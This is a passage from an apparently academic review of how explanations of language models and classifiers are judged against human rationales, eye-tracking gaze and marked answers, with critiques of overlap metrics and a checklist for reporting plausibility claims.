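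The input format may also have put the marks at a disadvantage. The networks received the gaze data as a value for each position in the sentence, but the marks as an unordered list of words. When Alaçam and colleagues gave the positions of the marked words instead, results improved for LLaMA 2 and Mistral but worsened for the two BERT models.

A gaze measure can help predict a rating without showing which words led to it. Average pupil size was the best gaze measure for the BERT trained on hate speech, but it was unrelated to the classifier's word scores. Pupils widen when people are emotionally aroused, so pupil size might show that a sentence upset a participant but not which word did.

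The 2025 paper by Alaçam and colleagues uses the same recordings to separate differences of opinion from uncertainty. Participants made more fixations on sentences they later rated hateful. They also made more fixations, and looked back more often, when they were less confident. The share of words a participant marked predicted how far their rating would deviate from other people's, but no gaze measure from the reading step did. Adding gaze raised the average F1 score from 0.574 to 0.627 for a BERT model, and from 0.679 to 0.694 for a version trained on hate speech. These analyses concern ratings and confidence, so they don't show whether people looked at the words they marked.

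The language models in both papers are small by current standards. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (November 2026) uses a much larger one, Qwen3.5, but on questions about images. The model is given an image, a question and the places where a person looked, and writes out reasoning that leads to an answer. It doesn't see the correct answer while it writes, which is meant to prevent it from justifying an answer it already has. But the resulting text is still the model's reconstruction, guided by the person's gaze, and can't establish what that person was thinking.

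### Webcam gaze and answer spans

Brandl and colleagues asked whether researchers could use cheap webcam recordings of gaze in place of rationales to evaluate explanations. They used the part of WebQAmGaze, the webcam dataset by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which participants saw a question and then searched a text for the answer. They had data from 126 participants for English, 51 for Spanish and 19 for German.

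The rationales were the answers themselves. Crowd workers had marked them in the English texts for an older question-answering dataset, and professional translators had transferred them to the other languages. The English texts averaged 97 words, and their answers averaged 2.6 words.

To measure how well gaze identified the answer, Brandl and colleagues averaged each word's share of dwell time over all readers and calculated the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen word from the answer has a higher average share than a randomly chosen word from the rest of the text. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect result is 1. The ROC-AUC was about 0.6 for English and Spanish and about 0.7 for German.

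Explanations of language models scored higher than human gaze. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored between 0.67 and 0.96, depending on the model and language, though most scores based on attention were below 0.65. The researchers had trained the models to output exactly these answers and left out the texts on which the models did badly, so a good explanation should point to the answer, while human readers also had to read the words around it. The higher scores therefore don't show that the models' explanations were more human than gaze.

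Several other things affected how well gaze identified the answer:

- **Where the answer was.** In the English texts, the score fell the later the answer came. Participants pressed a key when they had found it, so many of them probably never looked at the words after an early answer. Those words then had little or no dwell time, which made the answer stand out even if readers had not looked at it for especially long.
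- **How long the answer was.** Gaze did about ten percentage points better on short answers than on long ones. German answers were the shortest, at 1.6 words on average, which may partly explain the better result for German.
- **The quality of the recording.** Brandl and colleagues measured how often the software placed a person's gaze within 100 pixels of a dot that she was looking at. For two sets of English texts, the average was 23.8% among paid crowd workers and above 40% in two groups of unpaid volunteers. The volunteers who took part from home had the best recordings, and their gaze also identified the answer best, with a median ROC-AUC of 0.77 to 0.81.

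Better recordings may only partly explain the volunteers' higher score. Crowd workers earn more if they finish quickly, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that these workers spent less time reading than volunteers did. When Brandl and colleagues removed the people with poor recordings from the main dataset, the scores hardly improved.

Glasses seem to be a serious problem for webcam studies. Ten of the volunteers used the same laptop in a room with controlled lighting. The software placed the gaze correctly 54% of the time for the six without glasses, but only 20% for the four who wore them. The groups are tiny, but another study had similar trouble with reflections in lenses. Brandl and colleagues recommend asking participants whether they wear glasses. Researchers who excluded people with glasses would have to consider whether they were also excluding most older annotators.

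### Why an answer is not a classification rationale

Ribeiro and colleagues treat the marked answers as comparable to rationales because the answers contain the information needed to answer the question. That is reasonable for question answering, but it makes the results hard to apply to classification.

In question answering, the marked words are the answer rather than the reason for it. When someone labels a review positive and marks "superb" to explain why, the label and the reason are separate. But if the question is "What article was published in 1937?", the reader marks only the article's name. The evidence for that answer includes the date and the word "published", which the reader has to find and connect with the name but does not mark. A reader who looked at the date for a long time would therefore score worse when her gaze is compared with the marked answer, although she used the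 right evidence.

When readers look for an answer, it is also usually in one place, while the evidence for a sentiment label may be spread over a whole review and may conflict. Finding an answer involves no equivalent of "thin", a word that counts against the label but still matters for the decision. Gaze could therefore work quite well for finding answers and much less well for finding the evidence behind a sentiment label, or the other way round.

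Finally, crowd workers marked the answers, while the webcams recorded the gaze of a separate group of readers. The crowd workers marked what a majority considered correct. The readers sometimes gave a wrong answer, and their gaze may still have been a good record of how they reached it. Brandl and colleagues removed those readers from some of their analyses. This improves the match with the marked answers, but it does so by discarding the cases in which the two kinds of evidence should differ.

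### Do gaze and rationales favour the same explanation methods?

Even if gaze and rationales pick out different words, they could lead to the same conclusion about which explanation method is best. Brandl and colleagues tested this with five methods: gradient times input, layer-wise relevance propagation, first-layer attention, last-layer attention, and attention rollout, which combines attention across layers. They ranked the methods once by agreement with gaze and once by agreement with the marked answers. They did this for four models in three languages, which gave 12 pairs of rankings.

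In 9 of the 12 cases, the two rankings were significantly correlated, with Spearman correlations between 0.52 and 0.97. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. Brandl and colleagues conclude that gaze can be an alternative to rationales when those are too expensive to collect, but that webcam data can't yet fully replace good rationales.

The significance levels need some explanation, because five methods are very few to rank. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, the correlation is

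$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{20} \quad \text{for } n = 5.$$

With five methods and no ties, the sum of squared rank differences is always even, so the correlation can only be a multiple of 0.1, which rules out values such as 0.52 and 0.97. Only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test. Each published correlation must therefore use more than five points, but the paper doesn't give the number.

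Each method may appear three times, since the researchers trained every model three times with different random starting values. A correlation of 0.52 over 15 points would be just significant. But three runs of the same method are likely to give similar results, so they would not be independent evidence, and the significance levels would understate the uncertainty.

Attention from the first layer tended to rank higher when the reference was gaze than when it was the marked answers. Brandl and colleagues point out that earlier studies also found a strong correlation between gaze and attention in the early layers of language models.

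Early layers may respond to the length and rarity of words, as dwell time does. If so, an explanation method compared with gaze would score higher for resembling ordinary reading. WebQAmGaze could help to test this because it also contains ordinary readings of texts from the same collection. If first-layer attention agreed just as well with people who were not looking for an answer, we could learn little from its high rank about how people find answers.

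Someone choosing between explanation methods could therefore choose a different one using gaze than using rationales, even though the two rankings mostly agree. The difference would matter most if first-layer attention were one of the candidates.

### Comparing gaze and marks directly

De Langis and Kang compared gaze with annotators' marks word by word, a comparison missing from GAZE4HATE. They used 90 short texts, such as tweets and forum posts, in which three annotators had each highlighted the words that contribute to the style. Twenty other people then read the texts while an eye tracker recorded their gaze.

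Before each block of ten texts, the readers learned which style to expect, for example that the next tweets would be polite. They didn't choose a label themselves. Two of the ten texts didn't match the expected style. De Langis and Kang assumed that an impolite tweet among polite ones would surprise readers, who would look longer at the words that made it impolite. For comparison, they used the gaze of other participants who read the same tweet in a block of impolite ones.

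De Langis and Kang considered asking readers to classify the texts but decided against it, partly because classifying would draw attention to words both for and against a label. An impolite word, for example, matters when deciding whether a text is polite. This was a drawback for a study of style, but a record of a decision should include both kinds of words.

Gaze and marks hardly agreed, with most correlations between the scores close to zero. De Langis and Kang also selected the words that scored above the median on each measure and calculated the overlap. The intersection over union of gaze with marks, and of gaze with a classifier's integrated gradients, was between 0.26 and 0.31. The overlap of all three was 0.05 to 0.06.

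They describe this as some intersection between the measures, but chance would produce at least as much. If each of two measures selects half the words at random, they share a quarter of all words and together cover three quarters, so the expected IoU is

$$\frac{0.25}{0.75} \approx 0.33 .$$

For three measures, the chance level of overlap is 0.125/0.875, or about 0.14. With only three annotators, many words must have had the same score, so the selected sets may have contained fewer than half the words. That would lower the chance level, but the observed overlap would still be unimpressive.

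In "Thank you for your kind comment", annotators highlighted only "thank you", while readers spent more time on "your kind comment". Annotators also consistently highlighted "please", but it didn't reliably attract readers' attention. Both expressions are predictable enough for readers to take in at a glance, and any annotator would mark them because they are obviously polite. Annotators also marked more adjectives, whereas readers looked more at verbs and adverbs.

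The gaze measure was too weak to show that marks and decisions are unrelated. In a regression predicting dwell time, the effect of an unexpected style was just detectable (t = 2.4), while the effect of word length was far clearer (t = 31.9). The readers had also been told the style in advance, so they had little reason to look for evidence of it in most texts.

### Why marks agree better with models than gaze does

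In GAZE4HATE, gradient times input correlated with marks at 0.335 and with dwell time at 0.257. The difference has at least three possible causes, which have different consequences for anyone who scores model explanations against marks.

Gaze may simply be noisier than marks, since an annotator reads each sentence once and where her eyes land depends partly on chance. The two correlations would be equal after the correction for noise described earlier if marks were about 1.7 times as reliable as dwell time, because $(0.335/0.257)^2 \approx 1.7$. For example, reliabilities of 0.51 for marks and 0.30 for dwell time, neither of which would be surprising for a single reading, would make both corrected correlations 0.47.

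Marks may also leave out the influence of word length and other features of ordinary reading. Averaging over more readers doesn't reduce this influence as it would random noise. If this influence explains the difference, marks and gaze could reflect the same evidence, and marks would be the more convenient way to record it.

Another possible explanation is that annotators and classifiers both pick out obvious cue words. A classifier learns that "stupid" often appears in hateful sentences, and an annotator who has to justify a hateful rating knows that "stupid" will look like a good reason. They would then agree even if something else had led the annotator to that rating. If so, a classifier's high score against annotators' marks would overstate how closely its evidence resembles the evidence people use.

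The evidence for noise and for the influence of ordinary reading is stronger than the evidence for a shared preference. Volunteers with better webcam recordings produced gaze that matched the marked answers better, and word length dominated dwell time in the study by de Langis and Kang. The evidence for a shared preference is mainly examples such as "thank you", in which annotators mark obvious cues that readers pass over quickly. However, readers can still use a word they pass over quickly.

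GAZE4HATE could help decide between the explanations without new recordings. Half of its edited statements express hate through openly insulting words such as "stupid". The others, such as the one about the kitchen, contain no word that is hateful by itself. If a shared preference for obvious words explains the difference, marks should have a clear advantage over gaze in the openly insulting statements and little or none in the others. Alaçam and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy separately for the two types, but not the correlations with marks and gaze.

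Researchers could check for noise by averaging the dwell times of all 43 participants for each sentence and doing the same for the marks. If noise is the main cause, the two averages should agree about equally well with the classifier's explanations. If dwell time still agrees less well, adjusting it for the length and frequency of each word would show how much of the remaining difference comes from ordinary reading. These calculations would not isolate the effect of timing, because participants always marked words after rating the sentence.

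## Judging a claim that an explanation is plausible

A token F1 of 0.60 against human rationales describes the overlap between two sets of words. Researchers can use such a score to support at least four claims, which need different evidence:

| Claim | Human evidence it needs | Evidence about the model | Are post-decision rationales enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would find the explanation convincing | Reactions of readers who see it | None | No, though they can be a reasonable stand-in |
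| The explanation cites the words people cite | Words people marked to support the same label | None | Yes |
| The model attends to what people attend to | Gaze or mouse tracking during the same task, compared with ordinary reading | A measure of which words the model draws on | No |
| The model decides as people do | Process records, and people's labels for edited texts | Faithfulness tests, and the model's outputs for the same edited texts | No |

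A claim that an explanation overlaps with human highlights can easily become a claim that people would find it convincing. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes agreement with human highlights as a common proxy for plausibility. Sen, Samory and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of overlap scores, write that the overlap can help show how far human and machine reasoning converge. In the next sentence, they equate the overlap with how convincing an explanation would be.

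Post-decision rationales directly support only the claim that an explanation cites the same words people do. Even then, the annotators and the model must have answered the same question. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that if annotators marked only some of the evidence and the model marks all of it, the two sets differ by design. An annotator might mark "superb" in a review that also contains "brilliant", because one word seemed enough. An explanation that marks both words has a precision of 0.5, although the annotator would probably agree that "brilliant" supports the label too.

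### When a justification is the right standard

*Rubrik's Cube* (2025), a paper on grading explanations, quotes a later definition by Jacovi and Goldberg. Under that definition, an explanation is plausible if it is convincing as support for the model's prediction, even if the prediction is wrong or the explanation is unfaithful.

If plausibility means this, there is a good case for judging it against post-decision rationales. Someone who reads a classifier's explanation already knows the label and wants to see what supports it, as does an annotator who marks words after choosing or receiving a label. A moderator checking why a post was labelled hateful needs to find the offending words and doesn't need a record of where another reader looked. Such a record would be a worse standard, because it would penalise an explanation for leaving out words such as "throughout", which people look at for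 reasons unrelated to the label.

Some features that make these rationales poor records of a decision do no harm for judging plausibility. Marking only the words that favour the label is a fault in a record, but it gives readers the support they are looking for. An annotator is also right to choose words that a stranger would accept, even if something else persuaded her.

Giving annotators the label to justify has an advantage when the model is wrong. Sen, Samory and colleagues say overlap studies tend to ignore this case. If a classifier labels the example review negative and its explanation marks "thin", the overlap with the annotator's {acting, superb} is zero. But the annotator marked those words to support "positive", and "thin" is the best support for "negative" in the review. A fair test would give annotators the label "negative" and ask them which words support it, even if they think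 the review is positive.

Whether an explanation is plausible depends on the reader. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which might convince a layperson while a doctor notices that the reasoning is wrong. Crowd workers' rationales are therefore doubtful evidence of what would convince a specialist.

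### Why overlap is a weak measure of conviction

If plausibility is an effect on readers, as the defence of post-decision rationales assumes, then comparing the words an explanation marks with those an annotator marked can at best predict it. Sen, Samory and colleagues give the example "He's not too bad", in which an annotator has marked "not", "too" and "bad". An explanation that marks "not" and "bad" has a token F1 of 0.80, and so does one that marks "too" and "bad". The second leaves out the negation, so it would not convince readers that the sentence is positive.

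The layout of the marked words may matter too. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes a study that asked people to work out the label from the marked words alone and to say which style of explanation they preferred. It hypothesized that people would prefer unbroken phrases to scattered words, a difference that token F1 does not take into account.

Different overlap measures can also rank models differently. Muscato and colleagues trained hate speech classifiers in about ten ways and scored their explanations with IoU-F1 and AUPRC, which they class as measures of plausibility. The correlation between the two was 0.01 on HateXplain and 0.35 on a similar dataset of Portuguese comments. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, but if the correlation on HateXplain is close to zero, the two measures can't both be closely related to how convincing the explanations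 are.

Muscato and colleagues also asked five people to rate 40 explanations from 1 to 5. Their question about plausibility combined two questions, whether the highlights make sense and whether the rater would select similar words. A rater might accept a highlight she wouldn't have chosen, but she couldn't say so on the form. For a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two people gave the explanation a 4 and the others gave it a 3, a 2 and a 1. The published results are mainly two such examples and a remark that agreement was low, so they don't show whether explanations with more overlap got better ratings.

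Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested more directly whether arguments change people's minds. They took 100 everyday questions, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer, and had a language model write arguments for and against every answer. They then collected 3,000 ratings of how likely the answers were, on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared them with earlier ratings given without arguments.

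| Argument shown | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| For the answer, social questions | −0.26 | +0.47 |
| For the answer, general questions | −0.44 | +0.45 |
| Against the answer, social questions | −1.39 | −0.49 |
| Against the answer, general questions | −1.08 | −0.45 |

Arguments for wrong answers made people rate those answers as more likely, so a convincing explanation isn't necessarily a good one. Arguments for correct answers made people rate them as less likely, perhaps because people become suspicious when someone defends the obvious. Whether an argument convinces people therefore depends partly on what they already believed, which no overlap formula takes into account.

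Palta and colleagues studied written arguments, which can introduce new considerations. A similar experiment would work for highlights, though their effects are probably smaller because they only point to words already in the text. Readers would see a review with its predicted label and one of three sets of highlights: the model's words, the annotators' words, or the same number of random words. They would then rate how well the highlights support the label. If readers rated the annotators' words much higher than the random ones, human rationales would be a sensible stand-in for readers' judgments. Justifying the use of overlap with those rationales would also require that models' explanations get higher ratings as their overlap increases.

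### Attention that matches human marks

A model's attention can match the words that annotators marked without working like a reader's attention, despite the shared name. Some researchers train classifiers to produce such a match, usually by adding a penalty when attention goes to words that annotators did not mark. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested whether this training is useful because of the human marks. They trained some classifiers on human rationales and others on equal numbers of random words, chosen where possible from those that annotators had not marked.

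The random words often improved classification about as much as the human rationales did. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues suspect that both kinds of training add noise, which keeps a classifier from memorising its examples. To check, they shuffled the labels, leaving nothing to learn except the individual examples. Ordinary classifiers soon began to memorise them, while those with either kind of attention training did not.

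Training on human rationales changed the attention weights but had little effect on SHAP explanations of the same classifiers. Either the classifiers still relied on much the same words, or the SHAP explanations did not reflect the change. Either way, a better match between attention and human rationales is weak evidence that a classifier decides differently. SHAP explanations agreed better with human rationales when classifiers were more accurate. This fits a warning reported in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) that checking whether an explanation looks reasonable may only test the model's accuracy.

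Human rationales had a clear advantage when the training data contained a misleading shortcut. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that the positive ones had exclamation marks and the negative ones had question marks. With three quarters of the reviews altered, an ordinary BERT classifier had an F1 of only 0.55 on unaltered reviews. One type of attention training raised this to 0.83 with human rationales but only to 0.57 with random words. The rationales came from Zaidan and colleagues' dataset, where annotators were given most of the labels. Such rationales can evidently steer a classifier towards relevant words even if they don't record how anyone decided.

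The study by Muscato and colleagues casts doubt on the high IoU-F1 that Eilertsen and colleagues reported after training a classifier on HateXplain's rationales. Muscato and colleagues retrained this type of classifier with different targets for its attention:

| Target for attention | HateXplain, IoU-F1 | HateXplain, AUPRC | Portuguese comments, IoU-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words most annotators marked | 0.539 | 0.753 | 0.716 |
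| Randomly sampled words | 0.557 | 0.681 | 0.373 |

On HateXplain, random words led to the highest IoU-F1 in the main comparison. Their lead over human marks is small, and each figure comes from a single training run, but the result means that a high IoU-F1 on this dataset isn't enough to show that a classifier has learned from human rationales. Human marks still led to a higher AUPRC, and on the Portuguese comments they were far ahead on both measures. Annotators also agreed much more on the Portuguese comments, with an average IoU of 0.67 compared with 0.35 on HateXplain. An overlap score may be more informative when the annotators' marks are consistent.

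### Claims about how a model decides

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* addresses a related overstatement in studies that use language models to predict and explain people's choices. It distinguishes between predicting what people choose, producing a sensible rationale for the choice, and identifying what actually produced the choice. Success at the first two is not enough for an explanation, because a program that predicts choices could pass its answers to a second program that makes up good reasons for them.

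The paper's main example is a model that predicts how people choose between gambles and attributes their choices to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains. To support this explanation, researchers would have to change something specific to loss aversion, such as whether the same outcome counts as a loss or as a smaller gain. They would also have to show that a model that invents reasons after seeing the choice would fail the test.

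One objection is that people's reports of their own reasons are unreliable too, so it is unfair to demand more from a model. The paper replies that cognitive scientists don't take those reports at face value either. This is a good answer, and it also applies to human rationales. If a model's highlights match an annotator's, both may be good justifications without necessarily showing how the decision was made.

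The paper does not discuss overlap scores, but its standard suggests how to test whether a classifier decides as people do. Researchers could give people and the classifier the same edited reviews and compare how each edit changes their answers. Suppose that changing "superb" to "adequate" lowers the share of people who choose "positive" by 0.30 and the classifier's probability of "positive" by 0.32, while changing "throughout" to "overall" has no effect on people but lowers the classifier's probability by 0.25. The classifier would then respond to "superb" much as people do but also rely on a word that they ignore. Even identical effects would not prove that people and the classifier process a review in the same way, since readers who stop at the first clear opinion can give the same labels as readers who weigh the whole review.

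Such tests are harder with large language models. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note that a language model may still assign a sentiment to a text after every sentiment word is removed, or refuse to answer because the edited text looks odd. Its answers can also vary between identical runs or change when a comma is removed. Researchers therefore need natural-sounding edits, repeated runs, and harmless edits for comparison.

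### Matching explanations with similar human evidence

It seems natural to compare each kind of explanation with the human evidence it most resembles. An attribution method computes which words contributed to a prediction, so its counterpart would be a process record. A self-explanation that a language model writes after its answer would correspond to a post-decision rationale, because both are produced after the label is chosen.

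This pairing helps in designing a study because it encourages researchers to give people and models the same task in the same order. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, Brandl and Eberle did so with four language models that are small by current standards. For film reviews and news articles about forced labour, the models chose a label first and then listed the words or passages that supported it. For Climate-Fever, a dataset of claims about climate change, annotators and models marked evidence before they labelled the claim.

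The table shows the chance-corrected agreement between models and people (Cohen's kappa).

| Texts | How people marked them | Agreement with the models |
|---|---|---|
| English film review sentences from Jakobsen and colleagues | After choosing a label | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| A second set of English film review sentences | For a supplied label | Mostly 0.4 to 0.6 |
| News articles about forced labour | To justify a label they chose | 0.12 to 0.48 |
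| Climate-Fever | Before labelling the claim | 0.12 to 0.24 |

Agreement was lowest where people had marked the evidence first, but the difficulty of the task could also explain this. The Climate-Fever task was much harder than judging film reviews. Annotators had to mark words as supporting or contradicting the claim, and the models labelled the claims poorly, with macro F1 scores from 0.24 to 0.45. Agreement among the annotators was also low, at 0.36. Brandl and Eberle attribute the low scores to the difficulty of the task.

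The best model scored 0.24 and pairs of annotators scored 0.36, but the true gap is probably larger because of how the models were scored. The researchers compared each model with the combined marks of three people, which are less erratic than one person's, and counted only the pieces of evidence that the model had classified correctly.

Even in Climate-Fever, the marks partly reflect decisions the annotator has made. An annotator who marks a word as supporting or contradicting the claim has already judged that piece of evidence, though they have not yet chosen the overall label.

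The two sets of English film reviews show no obvious difference between rationales from annotators who chose the labels themselves and rationales from those who were given them. But the set with self-chosen labels had about eight annotators per sentence, while the other had two. Brandl and Eberle also used only marks from annotators who had chosen the correct label, which removed the people whose reasons were most likely to differ.

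One weakness of the pairing as a rule for choosing the human reference is that an attribution method also starts from a label. To compute gradient times input, one first picks the output to explain, such as "positive". Words with positive scores favour that label, much like the words an annotator marks to support it, whereas a process record includes words for and against the label.

Attributions also reflect influences that have no equivalent in human evidence. Brandl and Eberle found that the highest attribution scores often went to the marker that opens a text, or to dates and the names of news agencies. Irrelevant factors, such as word length, also affect gaze. Attributions and gaze can therefore disagree for reasons that have little to do with the decision.

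A model's self-explanation resembles a post-decision rationale only in its timing. An annotator may remember some of what she considered, but Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues argue that a language model generates its explanation in the same way as its answer, without access to information about how the answer arose. They add that asking for an explanation can change the answer, as it can with people. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is neither a post-decision rationale nor a process record. It comes before the answer, as a process record does, but the answer may be fixed before the model writes most of the reasoning.

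The available results don't follow the pairing closely either. In GAZE4HATE, attributions agreed better with marked words than with gaze. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) reports that attributions sometimes agreed with human rationales better than self-explanations did. Further training on the classification task considerably improved agreement with the human rationales for attributions such as gradient times input, but not for self-explanations. The human marks stayed the same, so the match depends on the model's training as well as on the kind of explanation.

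The two studies also disagree about faithfulness. *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale* (2024) found self-explanations less faithful than attributions, whereas Brandl and Eberle found that masking the first few words from self-explanations changed the models' answers more than masking the first few from attributions. But Brandl and Eberle ordered the self-explanations' words by searching for those whose removal changed the answer most, while they ordered the attributions' words by the attribution methods' own rankings. When they masked the self-explanations' words in random order, the effect was weaker. They also tested only correct predictions, while the 2024 study included wrong ones.

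A fair test of the pairing needs both kinds of explanation and both kinds of human evidence for the same texts. Let $r$ be the correlation between an explanation and a human reference, corrected for noise. The pairing predicts that

$$(r_{\text{attribution, process}} - r_{\text{attribution, marks}}) - (r_{\text{self, process}} - r_{\text{self, marks}}) > 0 .$$

Suppose attributions correlate at 0.40 with process records and 0.45 with marks, while self-explanations correlate at 0.25 with process records and 0.55 with marks. The result is (0.40 − 0.45) + (0.55 − 0.25) = 0.25. This would support pairing attributions with process records and self-explanations with marks, even though both kinds of explanation agree better with marks. GAZE4HATE already contains gaze and marks, so researchers would only have to add self-explanations for its sentences.

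Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to choose the human data for comparison according to the claim. Post-decision rationales are suitable for testing whether an attribution method gives readers good reasons, even though attributions are not justifications. A claim that a self-explanation names the words people use while deciding needs evidence of how people decide, even though the model wrote the explanation after answering.

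### What to report

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* ends its proposal with a list of things to report, including the exact claim, the evidence suited to it, and the weaker explanations that the evidence rules out. A version for plausibility scores could look like this:

1. State which of the four claims the score is meant to support.
2. Report whether people marked the words before or after the label, and who chose the label. If this is unknown, write "not reported".
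3. Quote the instructions to the annotators and, for self-explanations, the prompt to the model.
4. Describe the annotators, and explain how their marks were combined.
5. Say whether the score includes wrong predictions, and which label the human marks support in those cases.
6. Give the formula and the cut-off for turning scores into marked words.
7. Report the score of random words and the agreement between annotators. If the model was trained on human rationales, also train one on random words.
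8. For a claim about conviction, report readers' judgments and the exact question they answered.
9. For a claim about decisions, report what happened when people and the model saw the same edited texts.
10. Limit the conclusion to the task, language and kind of reader in the study.

The best Climate-Fever result shows the difference this makes. A vague summary might be: "Gemma3 gives plausible explanations and weighs evidence about climate claims much as people do." A more precise version would be:

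Gemma3-12B marked evidence for about 100 English claims from Climate-Fever. Its marks agreed with the combined marks of three personally instructed annotators at a kappa of 0.24, counting only evidence that the model classified correctly. Pairs of annotators agreed at a kappa of 0.36. Both the model and the annotators marked the evidence before labelling the claim. These scores measure agreement on which words support or contradict a claim, but the study did not test whether readers find the model's marks convincing or whether the marked words influenced the annotators' labels.
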